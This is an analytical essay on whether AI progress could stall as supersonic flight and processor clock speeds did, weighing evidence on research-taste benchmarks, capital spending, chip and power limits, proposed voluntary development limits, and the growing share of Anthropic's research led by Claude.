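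Customers who delay upgrading to stronger models can fall behind their rivals. Genewein and colleagues give the example of computer security, where defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and both sides have a reason to keep spending more. A programmer who only wants help with routine code is under no such pressure. Prices show how much customers could save by using older or smaller models, but not how many choose to. Still, the AI market does not resemble the market for supersonic travel, where most customers could not afford the faster flights.

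### Tasks with checkable answers

Processor makers responded to the clock-frequency stall by adding cores, which helped people whose work could run in parallel. AI developers have likewise made their fastest progress on tasks with checkable answers. If they keep shifting effort toward these tasks, a chart of AI performance on them could keep rising while performance on other work improves much more slowly.

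Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this concern by hiding the scoring method in four of their eight research tasks. The table shows how efficiently two models used computing time compared with the best human expert, who could see the score.

| | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 5.0 relative to Opus 4.5 | 8 times | 9.5 times |

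Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by half or more, but the newer model's advantage did not shrink. Vague goals seem to have lowered performance without slowing its growth. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and even the tasks with hidden scores had a definite score at the end.

Models do worse at tasks that require judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with the work that human researchers later published in four fields. The models reached only 18 percent of the human level in matching the ideas and 26 percent in matching the literature cited. They often found the right general direction but rarely the specific approach. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so the models had probably not found opportunities that people had missed.

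Anthropic built a similar test, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

If the strongest AI models stopped improving, developers could compete on price instead of ability, as aircraft makers competed on fuel efficiency after speed stopped rising. Customers might gain a great deal, because the price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. But the shift would also weaken the incentive to make the strongest models better.

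### Money, power and chips

Spending on AI was still growing quickly in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which add up to as much as $740 billion for the year. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of this spending is not on AI.

Investors became more nervous in the fall. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported, and Reuters described worries about financing and about whether the spending would pay off. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money for more construction, though they don't stop construction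 directly.

A freeze in spending would slow AI progress without necessarily stalling it. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three yearly factors:

hardware 1.5 × spending 2.5 × algorithms 3 ≈ 11

If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year. After five years, developers would have about a hundredth of the effective compute they would have had under the full trend. The slope on a logarithmic chart would fall by almost 40 percent, which is well short of a stall. But it could fall further, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

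Power and chips can limit growth even when money is available. Ord calculates that increasing Grok 4's total training compute a millionfold would use five years of the world's electricity, which would be impractical on any budget. The scarce resource differs between countries. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Companies can relieve such shortages by building power stations and chip factories, though this takes years, whereas they could not have built their way past the thermal energy that makes transistors leak.

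### Rules that could slow development

No law in force in late 2026 limits AI the way the 1973 ban limited supersonic flight over the United States. The European Union comes closest. The Next Web reported that the European Commission has been able to restrict the sale of general-purpose AI models there since August 2026. Local opposition might have a similar effect if it blocked data centers, and Reuters reported that investors' worries include slower construction after the US midterm elections.

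Some of the strongest calls for limits come from AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Pachocki then proposed that each company adopt common limits based on log-perplexity and other measures. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on pre-training results.

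The ban on supersonic flight limited speed, although the concern was noise. A limit on log-perplexity would likewise restrict something measurable instead of the danger itself. Log-perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a company could comply with the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable.

These proposals are voluntary, and calls for a slowdown have not yet led to one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

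### AI in the search for its own substitutes

The most important difference between AI and the stalled trends is that AI can help with its own development. A language model can write code, design experiments and suggest changes to the next model, whereas a disk drive cannot look for a better way to record data. If AI speeds up research enough, substitutes for today's methods might arrive earlier than if people did all the work.

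Feedback of this kind is not entirely new. Kurzweil pointed out that engineers design new computers on existing ones. Clock frequency still stalled, because better design tools could not stop electrons from leaking. AI research could also run into an obstacle that more research effort doesn't remove. The evidence so far covers how much of the research AI does and how well it does it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of work on a scale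 from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The 26 percent figure comes from Claude's developer, which used Claude to rate Claude, so it needs an outside check. Even if it is right, it measures AI's share of the work rather than the gain in speed. Amdahl's law, which describes the limited benefit of extra processor cores, applies here too. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74 percent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the remaining work would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast.

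How far faster staff speed up progress is itself in dispute, because researchers also depend on computing power. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity in the spring of 2026, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed and guessed that people working five times as fast would be enough. It put the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at eight. A simple formula shows what the disagreement means:

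speed of progress = (speed of labor)^β

| Speed of labor needed to double progress | β | Progress if labor is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

The same gain in productivity could therefore speed up progress by 30 percent or by 80 percent. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled by the fall fits any of these rows, depending on how much productivity had risen by then, which outsiders can't easily check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had concluded in January in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was insufficient to forecast how automated AI research would develop.

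Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal experiment directly measured one part of research judgment. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data or improving a small language model, a researcher, either a person or an AI model, had up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researcher chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent carried out the experiments in every case, so the researcher's programming skill made no difference. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best attempt on each task set the standard.

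Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard at reaching a given result (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But their final scores, regardless of how long the models took to reach them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

Both results can be true because returns diminish within each task. Suppose that every doubling of computing time adds 10 percent of the expert's final score. A model that finishes 10 percent above the expert matches the expert after 20 of its 40 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient. One that finishes 20 percent above matches the expert after 10 hours and counts as four times as efficient. Modest gains in the final score correspond to large gains in efficiency, so a forecast based on TasteVal depends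 heavily on whether it extrapolates scores or efficiency.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by the models. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either, so the result doesn't separate AI from people. Most of the better submissions by both models and people combined known methods in new ways.

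On this evidence, AI is better at extending current methods than at finding a substitute for them. Extending them may be enough for some time. Genewein and colleagues report that most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small improvements and few from breakthroughs. If current methods stop producing gains, however, progress will depend on an ability that AI has not shown on TasteVal. The experiment also provided researchers with a problem, a quick way to score their work and a single chip, whereas a leading laboratory has to choose its problems and test ideas at great expense.

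In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on people and organizations than on gains in capability. A model might quickly find a promising drug, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Their argument is about the service people get from AI, which can improve slowly while a performance metric rises. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not predicting that time horizons will stall. Slow adoption could still affect time horizons indirectly if it reduced the revenue that pays for research.

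Their evidence on AI research itself is a more direct challenge. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic described three possible futures in June 2026, including one in which the trend stalls but existing models still reshape the economy.

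The table compares AI in December 2026 with the stalled trends. "Shared" means that AI has the feature named in the first column.

| Feature linked to stalls | AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The next gain is very expensive | Shared | Returns on reinforcement learning diminish steeply, although better methods have offset much of the cost |
| No competitive substitute is ready | Unknown | Reasoning models arrived in time and pre-training sped up again, but the next substitute is unproven |
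| Buyers would not pay for more | Not shared | Agents cost far less than the human work they replace, though some buyers can use older models |
| Another metric could serve buyers | Shared | Developers can focus on checkable tasks or on making the same ability cheaper |
| Funding stops growing | Not shared | Capital spending rose sharply in 2026, but falling share prices could change this |
| Rules block the way forward | Not shared | Limits on the pace of development are still voluntary proposals |
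| The technology cannot help find its own substitute | Unknown | AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, but TasteVal found no invented methods |
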